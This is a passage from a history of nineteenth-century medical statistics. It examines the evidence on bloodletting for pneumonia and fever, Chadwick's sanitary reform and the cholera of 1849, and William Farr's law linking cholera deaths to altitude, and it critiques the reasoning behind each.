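Louis's figures did not prove that early bleeding kills, either. Louis himself noted that there were nearly twice as many patients over fifty among those bled on the first day as among those bled later. Anyone who died on the third day could only belong to the early group, which is the same problem as with Rush's seven bleedings. Louis suspected a similar problem, that the late group had already passed the worst of the illness, but he compared the severity of symptoms in the two groups and found no difference. That comparison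 left out patients who had died before they could be bled late. The numbers were also small. A modern reanalysis found that a gap this large would appear about 7% of the time if the timing of bleeding made no difference.

Louis concluded that bleeding had narrow limits, but he went on recommending it for severe inflammation of important organs. He also preferred the lancet to leeches but gave no figures to support this preference. It is hard to tell how much his book changed practice, because Broussais was already losing support when it appeared.

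In *Der Aderlass in der Lungenentzündung* (1849), Joseph Dietl, a physician in Vienna, compared bleeding for pneumonia with tartar emetic, a poisonous antimony compound that causes vomiting, and with diet alone. Louis could not make this comparison. Only about one in thirteen or fourteen of the patients on diet alone died, so most people evidently recovered without being bled. But Dietl published few details about those who died, so a sceptic could suppose that the patients on diet had been younger or less ill.

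A sceptic could also cite good results from bleeding. In 1840 Joseph Skoda, another Viennese physician, reportedly used heavy bleeding and tartar emetic to treat 64 women with pneumonia, and one died. But enough of his male patients died that year to bring his overall death rate to one in eight. Without comparable groups of patients, a physician could find figures to support almost any treatment of pneumonia.

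### Averages and the patient in the bed

Many physicians rejected the numerical method altogether. They argued that no two patients are alike, so an average over 77 other patients cannot tell a physician how to treat his own. Louis replied that these differences were why physicians had to count. He imagined an epidemic in which five hundred patients, taken indiscriminately, received one treatment and another five hundred received a different one. Nobody could judge each case with mathematical precision, he argued, but if the same errors occurred in both groups, they would cancel out.

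The objection is partly right, because an average can hide a treatment's benefit to some patients. Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 of every 1,000 patients are robust, and that bleeding cuts deaths among them from 30% to 20% but raises deaths among the other 800 from 20% to 25%. If nobody is bled, 220 die, and if everyone is bled, 240 die. Bleeding does harm on average, but a physician who bled only the robust patients would lose 200.

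A physician would have to know which patients bleeding helped, though, and only a comparison among robust patients could show him that it helped them. Physicians who argued for judging each patient individually rarely offered such a comparison. If a physician can't tell in advance who will benefit, the average result is his best guide, even for a single patient.

Louis was too confident that errors would cancel out. In large groups, they do so only if they are unrelated to the treatment. An excess of elderly patients among those bled early biases the result in the same direction every time, and adding more patients chosen the same way would not remove that bias. The thousand patients he imagined, taken indiscriminately, would have been a much better test than the 77 he studied.

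### The Edinburgh dispute

By the 1850s most Edinburgh physicians had almost stopped bleeding patients, though no trial had persuaded them to. *Therapeutic Explanation and the Edinburgh Bloodletting Controversy* (Warner, 1980) traces the change to the city's epidemics. A fever that arrived in 1817 caused a high temperature, a hard, fast pulse and delirium. Wine and cold water seemed useless, and within months physicians were bleeding almost everyone. In another epidemic, from 1826 to 1829, they generally took 20 to 24 ounces of blood at a time, until the patient fainted. A former student remembered a hall floor so slippery with blood that it was hard to cross.

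In the next major epidemic, in 1831, patients were weak from the start and fainted after losing two or three ounces of blood, so physicians stopped bleeding them and turned to alcohol and other supportive treatments. In the following years they largely stopped bleeding pneumonia patients as well. But they did not conclude that bleeding was a bad treatment, and leading physicians went on recommending it in print long after they had given it up on the wards.

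William Pulteney Alison, the senior figure in Edinburgh medicine, argued that physicians had been right to bleed patients in 1820 but were also right not to in 1850, because the diseases themselves had changed. He believed that since the early 1830s inflammatory diseases had shifted from a strong ("sthenic") type, which called for bleeding, to a weak ("asthenic") type, in which patients could not bear it. Others thought that the human body had changed instead, and blamed town life, tobacco, tea and coffee, or railway travel.

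Alison had some evidence, because the fevers had changed. The earlier epidemics were of relapsing fever and the later one was of typhus. These are separate diseases caused by different bacteria, but physicians of the time thought they were two forms of one fever. Relapsing fever also subsides on its own after several days and then returns, so a physician who had just bled his patient would often see the temperature fall.

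The argument was much weaker for pneumonia. Alison relied on his own impressions of patients, and on the surprisingly good results of homeopaths, who treated pneumonia without bleeding. Homeopathic remedies are usually so dilute that these patients had in effect received only rest and food. The obvious conclusion was that people with pneumonia did not need bleeding, but Alison concluded that the disease must have changed into a form that rest and food could cure. Warner thinks much of the theory's appeal came from doctors' anxiety about their profession's status, since the alternative was to admit that revered teachers had harmed patients for decades.

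John Hughes Bennett, a younger professor who had trained in France and Germany, argued in an 1855 lecture to students that inflammation had never changed and that bleeding for it had always been useless or harmful. In his theory, fluid leaked from the blood into the inflamed lung. Tiny particles in the fluid then formed cells, and the body cleared the fluid as these cells broke down. He thought bleeding starved this process, so he gave his patients beef tea and nourishing food. He also produced hospital statistics in which deaths from pneumonia fell as bleeding declined.

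The statistics were consistent with both men's views, because Alison also expected fewer deaths if patients could now recover from the disease with rest and food. Both agreed that the typical pneumonia patient of the 1850s should not be bled. They disagreed mainly about patients of the 1820s, and it was too late to run a trial on them. Louis's figures were more relevant to this dispute, because he had left La Charité in 1826, before the supposed change. Prompt bleeding had not saved his patients. But they were Parisians, and all of them had been bled, so there was no unbled group for comparison.

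Bennett was right about bleeding, but his theory that cells form from particles in a fluid was wrong; they come from other cells. He was also wrong to credit laboratory science with the decline of bleeding, which began in the early 1830s, before he had qualified. Alison was more careful. Carter notes in *Edinburgh Bloodletting Controversy* that Alison accepted that modern pathology had played a part but denied that it was the whole explanation.

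### Bleeding without humours

By then, physicians had justified bleeding with several incompatible theories. Galen's followers bled feverish patients to correct their humours, Rush did it to calm the blood vessels, and Broussais did it to relieve an inflamed organ. Refuting any one of these theories would not have stopped the practice, because physicians who gave up one reason for bleeding could find another. In Edinburgh, however, the theory survived after the practice had nearly disappeared. The influential physician William Osler still recommended bleeding for pneumonia in 1892.

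Doctors still bleed patients for a few conditions. In haemochromatosis, usually an inherited disorder, the gut absorbs too much iron, which builds up and damages the liver, heart and other organs. The body cannot effectively excrete the surplus, but taking a pint of blood removes about a quarter of a gram of iron, and the body then uses stored iron to replace the lost red cells. In polycythaemia vera, the bone marrow makes too many red cells, which thickens the blood and makes dangerous clots more likely. Bleeding lowers the proportion of red cells in the blood.

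A humoral physician might reasonably have called polycythaemia an excess of blood. But he diagnosed the excess from a flushed face and a full pulse, which a feverish patient with a normal amount of blood may also have. A modern doctor measures the iron stores or the proportion of red cells, takes blood until the figure reaches a target, and does not bleed patients for pneumonia.

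## Chadwick and reform against bad air, 1838 to 1858

Edwin Chadwick, a barrister with no medical training, was trying to prevent fevers while Edinburgh's physicians argued about how to treat them. According to Undark's *The Forgotten Reformer Who Made Cities Livable*, he was one of the most hated men in Britain because he had largely shaped the Poor Law of 1834, which sent people who needed relief to prison-like workhouses. His work on poor relief showed him how vulnerable the urban poor were to disease, and in 1838 he managed an inquiry into disease and pauperism in London. The next year the government told the Poor Law Commissioners, whom he served as secretary, to extend the inquiry to the rest of England and Wales.

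Chadwick's answer was sanitary reform, a programme of drains, sewers, piped water, refuse removal and ventilation. He justified it by miasma theory.

### The report of 1842

The government's letter of August 1839 asked how widely the causes of disease named in the earlier London reports prevailed elsewhere, so the inquiry assumed its main conclusion, that filth caused disease, from the start. Chadwick sent questions to Poor Law boards, their medical officers and local physicians, and his *Report to Her Majesty's Principal Secretary of State For the Home Department* (1842) quotes the replies at length. In Glasgow he and the physician Neil Arnott walked through three courtyards, one behind another, each with its own dungheap, and learned that the dung paid a considerable part of the residents' rent. The report sold more than 100,000 copies.

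Most of the correspondents described fever in filthy places and blamed the filth. Exceptions did not trouble them much. One found less disease in Barnard Castle, in the north of England, than he expected from its crowded yards, and he attributed this to the river Tees carrying the impurities away.

The better testimony compared similar households. A Dr Baker described a row of 54 houses in Derby, all of similar construction and with similar tenants. Over one winter typhus attacked sixteen people in six adjoining houses in the middle, killing five, while the other 48 houses stayed comparatively healthy. Cesspools overflowed into an open ditch behind the six houses, but the ditch had been filled in on either side of them. Baker thought the connection too obvious to need comment, but typhus is spread by body lice, which pass easily between neighbours and could explain the cluster. Physicians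 of the time also confused typhus with typhoid, and if this was typhoid, the cesspools may well have been responsible. Every five houses shared a pump, so a modern investigator would be more interested in the water than the smell.

A surgeon named Crowfoot compared two Suffolk towns of nearly equal size. Beccles had begun to build drains about thirty years earlier, and Bungay had kept its open ones. Crowfoot counted burials in the parish registers:

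| Period | Beccles (drained) | Bungay (undrained) |
|---|---|---|
| 1811 to 1821 | 1 in 67 a year | 1 in 69 a year |
| 1821 to 1831 | 1 in 72 | 1 in 67 |
| 1831 to 1841 | 1 in 71 | 1 in 59 |

The comparison was sensible because it began when the two towns were about equally healthy. But burials in Beccles fell only slightly, and most of the gap comes from the rise in Bungay. Crowfoot had no census for 1841 and had to guess the population. He admitted that a new factory might have brought more people to Bungay than he allowed for, which would make its rate look too high, though he had also left out Catholics and Independents who buried their dead elsewhere. The figures suggest that drains helped, but the towns' burial rates could have diverged for other reasons.

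### Seventeen years in Manchester

Chadwick's most famous figures were average ages at death, which he calculated by adding up the ages of everyone who had died and dividing by the number of deaths. He set industrial Manchester beside Rutland, a small rural county:

| Class, including families | Manchester | Rutland |
|---|---|---|
| Professional people and gentry | 38 | 52 |
| Tradesmen (and farmers in Rutland) | 20 | 41 |
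| Mechanics and labourers | 17 | 38 |

The average age at death depends on how young a population is as well as on how dangerous the place is, so an average of 17 for labourers in Manchester does not mean that a labourer there could expect to live to 17.

Imagine two towns of 1,000 people with exactly the same risks. Every year 5% of the children die, at an average age of 2, and 2% of the adults, at an average age of 60. The first town has 200 children, so 10 children and 16 adults die. The second has 400 children, so 20 children and 12 adults die. The average ages at death are

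$$\frac{10 \times 2 + 16 \times 60}{26} \approx 38 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{20 \times 2 + 12 \times 60}{32} \approx 24$$

The second town looks far deadlier, although nobody in it runs a greater risk than a person of the same age in the first.

Manchester resembled the second town. Its population grew by half between 1821 and 1831, according to Geoff Gill's article for the Historical Association, and fast-growing towns have many young families. Rutland was losing its young people to the factories. One of Chadwick's witnesses noted both this migration and Manchester's larger share of children, but thought the migration made little difference.

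Chadwick made a related mistake when he wrote that more than 57% of the children born to Manchester's labouring classes died before the age of five. His figures showed that children under five accounted for 2,649 of the 4,629 labouring-class deaths in 1840. That is 57% of deaths, which would equal the share of newborns who died before five only if the population had stopped growing. In the imaginary towns, children face the same risk of dying but account for 38% of deaths in one and 63% in the other.

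Statisticians soon pointed out the flaw, among them William Farr of the General Register Office, which kept the national records of births and deaths. Hanley (2002), in *Edwin Chadwick and the Poverty of Statistics*, accepts the criticism but defends Chadwick's choice. To calculate life expectancy properly, Chadwick needed to know how many people of each age and class were alive, and nobody had counted them. Farr himself estimated life expectancy in 1840 and 1841 from crude death rates, which is unsound for similar reasons. Chadwick also tried to separate the effect of place from that of income by comparing people of the same class in different places.

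Manchester was more dangerous than the countryside. One person in 28 died each year in the township, against one in 63 in a favoured suburb. The suburb's residents were also richer, so these figures cannot show whether filth or poverty caused the township's higher death rate.

### Dirt or hunger

Chadwick wanted the figures largely to argue that poverty was not the main cause of early death. William Pulteney Alison, who defended Edinburgh's earlier bloodletting, held that destitution did more than filth to spread fever. Chadwick replied that wages in Manchester were about double those in Rutland, but Rutland's labourers died at more than twice the age of Manchester's. Even Manchester's gentry died no older than Rutland's labourers. If poverty were the main cause, he reasoned, the Rutland labourers should have died younger than those in Manchester.

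The reply has other weaknesses besides the problem with the averages. Rents in Manchester were more than double those in Rutland, and a good weekly wage did not help a family in the months when the mill was shut.

Alison compared floors in some tall Edinburgh houses, where the poorest families lived on the top two floors and more comfortable ones lived below. Foul air from the street should have been strongest near the ground, but the people upstairs caught fever more often. This is evidence against miasma, but it doesn't clearly show that hunger caused fever, since the poorest families probably also had the most crowded rooms. Arnott cited the kelp workers on Scotland's west coast as evidence against hunger as the cause. When their industry collapsed, they went cold and hungry, but they lived in scattered cottages and did not catch fever.

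If most of this fever was typhus, lice explain both observations. Lice thrive where people sleep packed together and cannot wash or change their clothes, and both poverty and bad housing lead to these conditions. Drains do not remove lice, although a good water supply helps people to wash.

Historians have criticised Chadwick on this point. Hamlin argues that his programme suited both the unpopular Poor Law Commission and governments that wanted to counter Chartism, the mass movement for working men's votes. The state could deal with filth by laying pipes, but if hunger caused disease, the remedy would have involved food, wages and relief, and Chadwick, as author of the workhouse system, would have had to answer for it. He had already objected in 1839 when Farr counted hunger as a contributor to many deaths.

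Hanley replies that Chadwick's view was more respectable than Alison made it sound. In 1842 a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, which included both Chadwick and Alison, reported that it could not trace the effects of destitution on mortality in Scottish towns. Hanley also notes that Chadwick never denied that the poor were sicker, and blamed this on the housing market and weak laws. This is a fair defence of Chadwick's honesty but weaker support for his conclusion, because a committee with poor data could have missed a large effect. Chadwick told Parliament that high wages and abundant food had given the labouring classes no protection from epidemics, and his list of remedies did not include food.

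### Pipes and the Act of 1848

Chadwick planned to use water to carry the filth away. Existing sewers were mostly large brick channels for rainwater, in which sewage settled and rotted. Chadwick wanted small glazed pipes instead. The same amount of water runs deeper and faster in a narrow, smooth pipe, so it scours the pipe rather than leaving a deposit. Every house would have piped water, and its waste would go straight into a regularly flushed drain. Chadwick estimated that this would cut the cost of removing refuse by hand and cart to a twentieth or a thirtieth. He hoped to put the sewage on farmland, where it would serve as manure instead of polluting streams. Towns would borrow the money and repay it over many years.

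Chadwick's plan did not depend on the details of miasma theory. He believed that smells caused disease, which led him to remove foul-smelling excrement, and excrement carries cholera and typhoid. He mainly wanted water for cleaning, but many people would drink it too. His correspondents had described the danger that cesspools posed to wells. In Brighton, residents dug their cesspools down through hard rock until the liquid drained away into the shingle, and a Dr Jenks concluded that this must contaminate the springs in the lower town.

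Parliament passed the Public Health Act in 1848, with cholera again approaching. The Act set up a General Board of Health in London, with Chadwick as its only salaried commissioner. A town could get a local board if a tenth of its ratepayers petitioned for one, or if its annual death rate was above 23 per 1,000. But the General Board could not force a local board to build anything, and the Act did not cover London. Gill reports that 284 towns had petitioned by 1853, of which 182 had approval for a local board and just 13 had finished their new sewers.

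The General Board claimed great success where work was complete. In 1854 it reported that replacing cesspools with sewer pipes in Lambeth Square, in London, had cut annual deaths from 30 per 1,000 to 13. Undark suggests the Board may have picked its best cases, and it probably did. One square has few residents, so a few deaths change the rate a lot. If the Board chose the square after an unusually bad year, the rate would have fallen anyway.

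### Cholera and the Board

Farr's *Report on the Mortality of Cholera in England, 1848–49* records 53,293 deaths from cholera in England and Wales in 1849. The Board published its own account in 1850. In the part reprinted as *Additional extracts from overview*, Ashley, Chadwick and Smith attributed the epidemic to an influence in the atmosphere that attacked people weakened by local conditions. They listed foul water as one of these conditions, along with damp, overcrowding and unsuitable food.

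The Board had better evidence about water than this suggests. In Manchester, a sewer had leaked into a well that supplied 30 houses, where 26 people caught cholera and 25 died. The residents of 60 houses in the same neighbourhood used other water, and none of them caught cholera. The two groups breathed much the same air, so the comparison came close to separating the effect of water from that of air. But the Board had classed water as only a predisposing cause, so it kept its theory. It also noted that 64% of London's cholera deaths had occurred near the Thames, but it mainly blamed vapour from the foul river and did not ask how many of the dead had been drinking from it.

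Other cases seemed to support the bad-air theory. In June 1849, workmen drained a canal near Cardiff and exposed stinking black mud to the sun. Cholera broke out in the houses beside it, with 33 cases among 117 people, and stopped after the canal was refilled. An outbreak that small could easily have ended by itself, but the sequence must have looked like an experiment confirming the theory.

The Board also opposed quarantine, which it thought useless against bad air and harmful, because the fear of contagion had led families to abandon their sick in 1831 and 1832. Quarantine also stopped trade, which made contagion an unpopular theory. The Board's main evidence against contagion was that cholera cases were scattered. London's first 28 cases in 1848 occurred in ten separate places, and the Board's investigator could find no contact between the first person attacked in one place and the sick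 in another.

That was a good argument against spread by touch but a poor one against spread from person to person by another route, such as a shared water supply. When nurses who looked after cholera patients fell ill, the Board found in every case that the nurse had neglected an earlier bout of diarrhoea, drunk too much or worked too hard. Some of the first patients in Britain were Prussian sailors who had just come from Hamburg, where cholera was raging, but the Board drew attention to the plums they had eaten on the voyage.

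Even so, its policy may have done less harm than its faulty reasoning would suggest. Many people who carry the cholera bacterium have mild symptoms or none, so they would have passed through most quarantines. The precautions of 1831 had also failed to keep the disease out. Advising against cholera hospitals was riskier, because it left families to handle the patient's soiled linen at home.

### Flushing the sewers into the Thames

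London had its own sewers commission, formed in late 1847, and Chadwick had chosen most of its members. To get rid of the smell around people's houses, the commission flushed deposits out of the sewers and into the Thames, from which many Londoners got their drinking water. Chadwick had written in 1842 that towns could avoid polluting streams, but the farms meant to take the sewage were not ready. Miasma theory gave him little reason to wait for them, because sewage diluted in a large river seemed much less dangerous than the immediate threat of a stench in the house.

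*London's Pulse*, the Wellcome Library's collection of medical officers' reports, includes an account of a cholera epidemic in the City of London during which the medical officer, John Simon, insisted on constant flushing into the river. According to the account, this made the epidemic worse. That is plausible, but it is much harder to say how many deaths the flushing added.

Grainger's *Sanitary report on epidemic cholera as it prevailed in London* gives the best figures. Cholera killed 14,601 people in London in 62 weeks, or one in every 151 inhabitants, compared with one in 255 in the epidemic of 1832 to 1833. This rise of about 70% in the death rate is what one would expect if the river had become more dangerous. But the earlier figure predates civil registration, and many deaths probably went unreported. More houses had also connected their water closets to the sewers between the two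 epidemics. London had about an eighth of the population of England and Wales but more than a quarter of the cholera deaths. That is also consistent with a more dangerous river, although crowded cities usually suffer more in epidemics.

The timing of the deaths does little to show whether flushing the sewers spread cholera. Cholera deaths in London fell to one a week in late April 1849, rose again in June and reached 2,026 in the week ending 8 September. The low number of deaths in spring does not rule out flushing as a cause, because flushing could not spread bacteria that were not in the sewers. Deaths began to fall in September as the prime minister removed Chadwick from the sewers commission, but the hot weather was also ending. At least 38,000 people died outside London, where the capital's sewers could not have affected them.

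Flushing may also have saved some people by clearing filth that would have seeped into wells and cellars. Measuring the net effect would require death rates, before and during the flushing, for households that drank river water and households that did not. Grainger counted deaths only by district and month, so his figures do not separate these households. Flushing did not start the epidemic, but it probably killed people who drank from the river, though their number cannot be estimated from his figures.

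By 1858, the Thames smelled so bad that politicians could not ignore it. The stink led to London's main drainage system, which engineers built between 1859 and 1874 (Halliday, 1997, *Sir Joseph Bazalgette and the Main Drainage of London*).

### Scutari

The most celebrated success of sanitary reform in the 1850s happened in a military hospital. During the Crimean War, Britain sent sick and wounded soldiers across the Black Sea to Scutari, opposite Constantinople. Florence Nightingale arrived with a party of nurses in November 1854, but deaths kept rising through the winter, mostly from disease, and peaked in February. In March 1855 a Sanitary Commission arrived, whose members included John Sutherland, who had investigated cholera for the Board of Health. The commissioners had the sewers flushed, the refuse carted away, the walls limewashed and the wards ventilated. By summer the death rate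 was a small fraction of what it had been.

Nightingale at first put much of the blame for the deaths on the state in which the men arrived, starved and exhausted after a winter in the trenches. After the war she went through the figures with Farr and concluded instead that overcrowding, bad drains and foul air in the hospital had been killing the patients, and that the commission's work had stopped this.

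She may have been largely right, but the fall in deaths does not prove it. Deaths peaked before the commissioners arrived. Spring would have brought some relief in any case, because cold weather had been crowding men together and weakening them. Fewer patients were arriving, so the wards were less crowded. The new patients were also stronger, because the army in the Crimea was getting better food, clothing and shelter.

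A change in the patients alone can greatly alter a hospital's death rate. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of soldiers who arrive starved and frostbitten die, and 10% of the rest. If half of the winter's patients arrive in that condition, 35% of all patients die. If only a tenth of the spring's patients do, 15% die, with no change in the hospital. A fairer test would compare men who arrived in a similar condition before and after the works, or compare Scutari with military hospitals that the commissioners had not yet reached.

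If the works did save lives, it would still be unclear how. Clean drains reduced the stench in the wards, but they also reduced the excrement on hands and in the water, and the commissioners made all their changes within weeks. Nightingale credited the improved air. According to the biographical article *Edwin Chadwick*, she worked with Chadwick and Farr between 1858 and 1871 on the campaign that led to the much stronger Public Health Act of 1875.

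## William Farr's law of cholera and altitude, 1852

In 1850 the General Board of Health asked the General Register Office for a list of the recent cholera cases by age and sex. William Farr, who compiled the office's statistics, responded in 1852 with a report containing 300 pages of tables and a hundred pages of analysis. He compared deaths by sex, weather, crowding, wealth and day of the week. In London, height above the Thames was linked to the death rate more consistently than any of these. Farr found a formula for a district's death rate based on its height, which Tulodziecki calls miasma theory's crowning achievement.

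### Disease as fermentation

Farr explained epidemics by the zymotic theory, which he named after the Greek word for a ferment. He took its chemistry from the German chemist Justus von Liebig, who thought fermentation needed no living thing. Liebig believed that yeast was gluten, a plant protein, that was breaking down. In his account, when a brewer adds yeast to wort, the breakdown spreads to the gluten in the wort and turns it into more yeast, while the sugar turns into alcohol and carbonic acid. Both changes stop when the gluten runs out.

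Farr supposed that the blood contains substances that a disease poison can convert into more of itself. The General Register Office's *Atmosphere, Thames water, and elevation*, a set of extracts from his report, gives his names for these poisons: varioline for smallpox, lyssine for rabies and cholerine for cholera. Nobody had isolated any of them, and Farr admitted he knew them only by their effects. But the theory explained how a trace of poison from a rabid dog's bite could make another dog rabid, which could then infect others. It also explained why people catch some diseases only once, since the first attack would use up the substance the poison needs.

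Much of this is close to germ theory, since Farr held that each disease had its own specific cause, which multiplied inside the patient. He was wrong to think that the cause was not alive and that it could form in decaying matter without any earlier case. He also believed that most of these poisons entered through the lungs (Eyler, 2001, *The changing assessments of John Snow's and William Farr's cholera studies*). In 1852 he left open whether cholerine entered the body through air, water or the skin, but he concentrated on air.

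### Poison rising from the Thames

The sewers of more than two million people emptied into the Thames, and the tides carried the sewage up and down through the city. Farr asked James Glaisher of the Royal Observatory how much water evaporated from the river. Glaisher's figures implied about four million gallons a day from the 2,245 acres of river in London. On an average night in the summer of 1849, the river stayed at about 64°F while the air fell to 52°F. Farr pictured vapour from the warm water condensing in the cold air and hanging over the city while people slept, with organic matter in it. He did not know how much organic matter rose with the vapour, and said that someone still had to find out.

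Farr compared the rising vapour to smoke, thickest near the surface. As it rose, he thought, it mixed with cleaner air and its organic matter broke down, so people higher up breathed a weaker dose. He also expected more poison on low ground because of poor drainage. Land level with the river could not drain, and it received the sewage of the streets above. A few feet of height made drains work, but several more feet added little.

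Deaths should therefore fall steeply over the first few feet above the river and more slowly after that. Farr could not work out from Liebig's chemistry how many feet of elevation would halve the death rate, so he had to calculate it from data on the deaths.

### The formula

Farr grouped London's 38 districts into terraces, each covering 20 feet of height. On the lowest terrace 102 people in 10,000 had died. He noticed that dividing 102 by two, three, four and so on came close to the death rates of the terraces above. He then replaced this rule of thumb with a formula:

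$$C = C' \times \frac{e' + a}{e + a}$$

Here *C* and *C'* are the cholera deaths per 10,000 people in two districts, *e* and *e'* are the districts' heights in feet above the Thames high-water mark, and *a* is a constant, 12.8. Without the constant, the formula would give an infinite death rate at river level. Farr also gave the constant a physical meaning. If people in their houses spend their days and nights an average of about 13 feet above the ground, the death rate is inversely proportional to the height at which they live. Thirteen feet seems high for people who worked at street level, though not absurd.

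Starting from 174 deaths per 10,000 at the high-water mark, the formula gives the following rates at 10 and 100 feet:

$$174 \times \frac{12.8}{22.8} \approx 98 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 174 \times \frac{12.8}{112.8} \approx 20$$

Farr's own series has 99 and 20, and differs from the formula by one death at three of the eight heights, presumably because of rounding.

| Height above high water (feet) | Calculated deaths per 10,000 | Observed deaths per 10,000 |
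|---|---|---|
| 0 | 174 | 177 |
| 10 | 99 | 102 |
| 30 | 53 | 65 |
| 50 | 34 | 34 |
| 70 | 27 | 27 |
| 90 | 22 | 22 |
| 100 | 20 | 17 |
| 350 | 6 | 7 |

The only large gap is at 30 feet, which Farr attributed to high death rates in Wandsworth, West London and Bethnal Green. Alexander Langmuir, for many years the chief epidemiologist at the CDC, plotted the figures in 1961 and thought they would be "impressive to any scientist at any time". Farr's contemporaries needed less persuading, because most of them already believed that foul air collected on low ground.

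The formula fits well, but Farr chose both the constant and the starting value to suit these same deaths. A formula with two adjustable numbers cannot fit just any eight points, so he had found a real pattern. However, the fit does not show whether the formula can predict deaths that he did not use to build it.

Death rates also varied widely around the averages. Five districts lay between two and four feet above the high-water mark, where the formula gives death rates of about 130 to 150. Their actual rates were 68, 97, 120, 153 and 181. In the parish of Lambeth, the rate fell from 163 beside the river to 90 at 8 feet, 55 at 56 feet and 5 at 128 feet. Farr took this as proof of a general law. The formula does predict a fall at each step, but its values for the last three places, 107, 32 and 16, are far from the actual rates. The figures for 100 and 350 feet each come from a single district,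 Marylebone and Hampstead respectively.

### Tests on new deaths

At Farr's request, William Duncan, Liverpool's medical officer of health, looked for the same pattern there. Eyler reports that Liverpool's deaths fit the law once Duncan had grouped the districts by height. Duncan, as quoted in *Law of Cholera* (1854), is more cautious. The grouped districts suggested "a relation" between height and mortality, but individual districts that differed in height by only two or three feet did not follow it. This supports a link with altitude in a second city, but not Farr's formula.

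*Law of Cholera* also quotes an objection from William Baly, who reported on cholera for the College of Physicians. Baly found many exceptions among London's smaller sub-districts, and concluded that altitude mattered largely because low areas had different inhabitants, worse houses and fouler air. He saw that altitude might be a proxy for other causes, but still thought foul air was one of them.

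Cholera returned to London in 1853, which allowed a better test. *Mortality from Cholera Influenced by Elevation* (1854) gives the early death rates for the five lowest terraces as 31, 16, 11, 4 and 3 per 100,000. Starting from 31, Farr's formula gives about 17, 11, 9 and 7 for the other four, which is very close for the second and third terraces but too high for the next two. Marylebone, at 100 feet, had a rate of 13, twice what the formula gives, but so few people had died by then that chance could explain much of this.

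*Results of the Cholera in 1854* reports that about 183,000 Londoners lived on marshy ground no more than a foot above the high-water mark. Cholera killed 148 in 10,000 of them in 1849 and 122 in 10,000 in 1854. Among those living at 80 feet or more, the rates were 15 and 10 per 10,000. The article suggests that an insurer in 1849 could have used altitude to set premiums for 1854, charging £12 to insure a life for £1,000 below 20 feet and £2 above 100 feet.

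This was a real success, and the insurer would have profited from it, since an insurer only needs to know who will die, not why. But someone who blamed dirty water would have predicted much the same pattern, because the second epidemic struck the same city, where most people on low ground still had dirtier water than people on high ground.

The law did worse elsewhere. Farr accepted that the figures might differ from place to place, but he expected cholera always to be deadlier on lower ground. Merthyr Tydfil, in the Welsh hills, had a higher death rate than Cardiff, its port. In Barnard Castle, far up the Tees, Farr recorded 138 deaths among 8,591 people, which is about the rate in the London districts at river level. (One of Chadwick's correspondents had thought that the river protected this town by carrying its filth away.)

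Farr attributed Merthyr's high cholera mortality to its open gutters and stagnant pools, and added that filth could make high ground as deadly as low. This was sensible, but it made the law harder to refute, because he could now blame local filth whenever cholera killed many people on high ground. The marshes were harder to explain. They were low, wet and full of rotting plants, yet cholera killed fewer people than average there, so rotting vegetation alone was evidently not enough to cause high mortality.

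### Why it fitted

Farr's report also contained a better explanation. He had sorted the same 38 districts by the source of their water:

| Main source of water | Districts | Deaths per 10,000 | Range across districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thames at Kew and Hammersmith | 6 | 15 | 8 to 33 |
| Amwell springs and the rivers Lea and Ravensbourne | 20 | 48 | 19 to 96 |
| Thames between Battersea and Waterloo Bridge | 12 | 123 | 28 to 205 |

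Marylebone, one of the highest districts, drank water from the Thames around Kew and Hammersmith, upstream of central London, where the river contained less of the city's sewage. Eight of the nine lowest districts relied mainly on the Southwark and Lambeth companies, which took water from the Thames in central London. In Rotherhithe, which had the highest death rate of all, some people drank from ditches and wells into which drains and cesspools leaked. Farr himself pointed out that the ninth low district, Westminster, was supplied by the Chelsea company and had the lowest death rate of the nine.

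Altitude was therefore largely a proxy for water quality. John Snow, a London doctor who believed that people caught cholera by swallowing it, had already written in 1849 that altitude affected cholera in London only through the drinking water. Sewage also runs downhill into low-lying wells. *Elevation and cholera* (Luque Fernandez, Schomaker and colleagues, 2012) describes this danger in modern African cities, where rain can wash excrement into shallow wells in the lower parts of town.

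Bingham, Verlander and Cheal (2004), in *John Snow, William Farr and the 1849 outbreak of cholera*, reanalysed Farr's figures for the 38 districts using logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of dying change with one factor while the others stay the same. They tested eight possible explanations of the death rates. Altitude, water supply and the poor rate, a local tax that funded poor relief, each had an independent effect. Altitude was not the most important, and water supply most deserved further investigation because of the size of its effect.

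An independent effect of altitude does not show that miasma theory was right, because the name of a water company is a crude measure of what people drank and does not account for sewage that soaked into wells on low ground. With only 38 districts, in which height, water and poverty tended to go together, no method can separate their effects very precisely.

Bingham and colleagues also argue that logistic regression would have changed Farr's conclusion. It might have changed his ranking of the causes, but probably not his theory. He already knew that death rates differed eightfold between the best and worst water supplies, and he explained this by arguing that dirty water gave off more poisonous vapour. Regression can show that deaths followed the water supply, but not whether people drank the poison or breathed it. According to Eyler, Farr still argued after the next epidemic that vapours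 from cisterns and taps got into the air of every room. By the time he reported on the epidemic of 1866, he had accepted drinking water as the main route, but he still kept a modified altitude law in that report.

### Altitude as advice

By itself, the law implied that people should live higher up. Farr advised those with the means to leave infected places for healthy districts, and armies to camp on high ground. He wanted founders of colonial towns to avoid low shores, even where these suited trade. He also went far beyond his evidence, claiming that low, marshy coasts produced people without liberty, science or virtue.

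Moving uphill would often have worked, because a family that left Bermondsey for Marylebone got cleaner water along with the new air. But nearly 600,000 Londoners lived less than 19 feet above the river, and most could not afford to move. Moving also did not help anyone who was already infected. In August 1849 a Wesleyan preacher whose wife, mother and two servants had just died of cholera went up to Hampstead for a change of air. He fell ill the next morning and died within eight hours.

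The formula also implied that people could protect themselves by moving upstairs. At river level, living ten feet higher should have cut the death rate from 174 to 98. Because cholera spreads through water, a family that moved upstairs but drank the same water would have gained nothing. Comparing deaths by floor in houses where equally poor tenants shared one water supply could have shown whether air or water was responsible. Alison had already compared floors in Edinburgh for fever and found more of it at the top.

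Farr's law linked cholera deaths to low ground, so it gave no reason to change a district's water supply. A parish that relied on it might have paid for drains, or for new houses on a hill, and continued to use the Southwark company's water.

Fortunately Farr did not rely on his altitude law alone. Miasma theory also condemned foul water, and he thought it vital that every household in the large towns have enough fresh water. He also repeated Snow's advice to avoid water contaminated by sewers or cesspools, wash hands before touching food, and scald the linen of cholera patients. Farr was not yet convinced by Snow's theory, but he wrote that nobody could prudently neglect these precautions.

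## John Snow's case for water, 1849 to 1866

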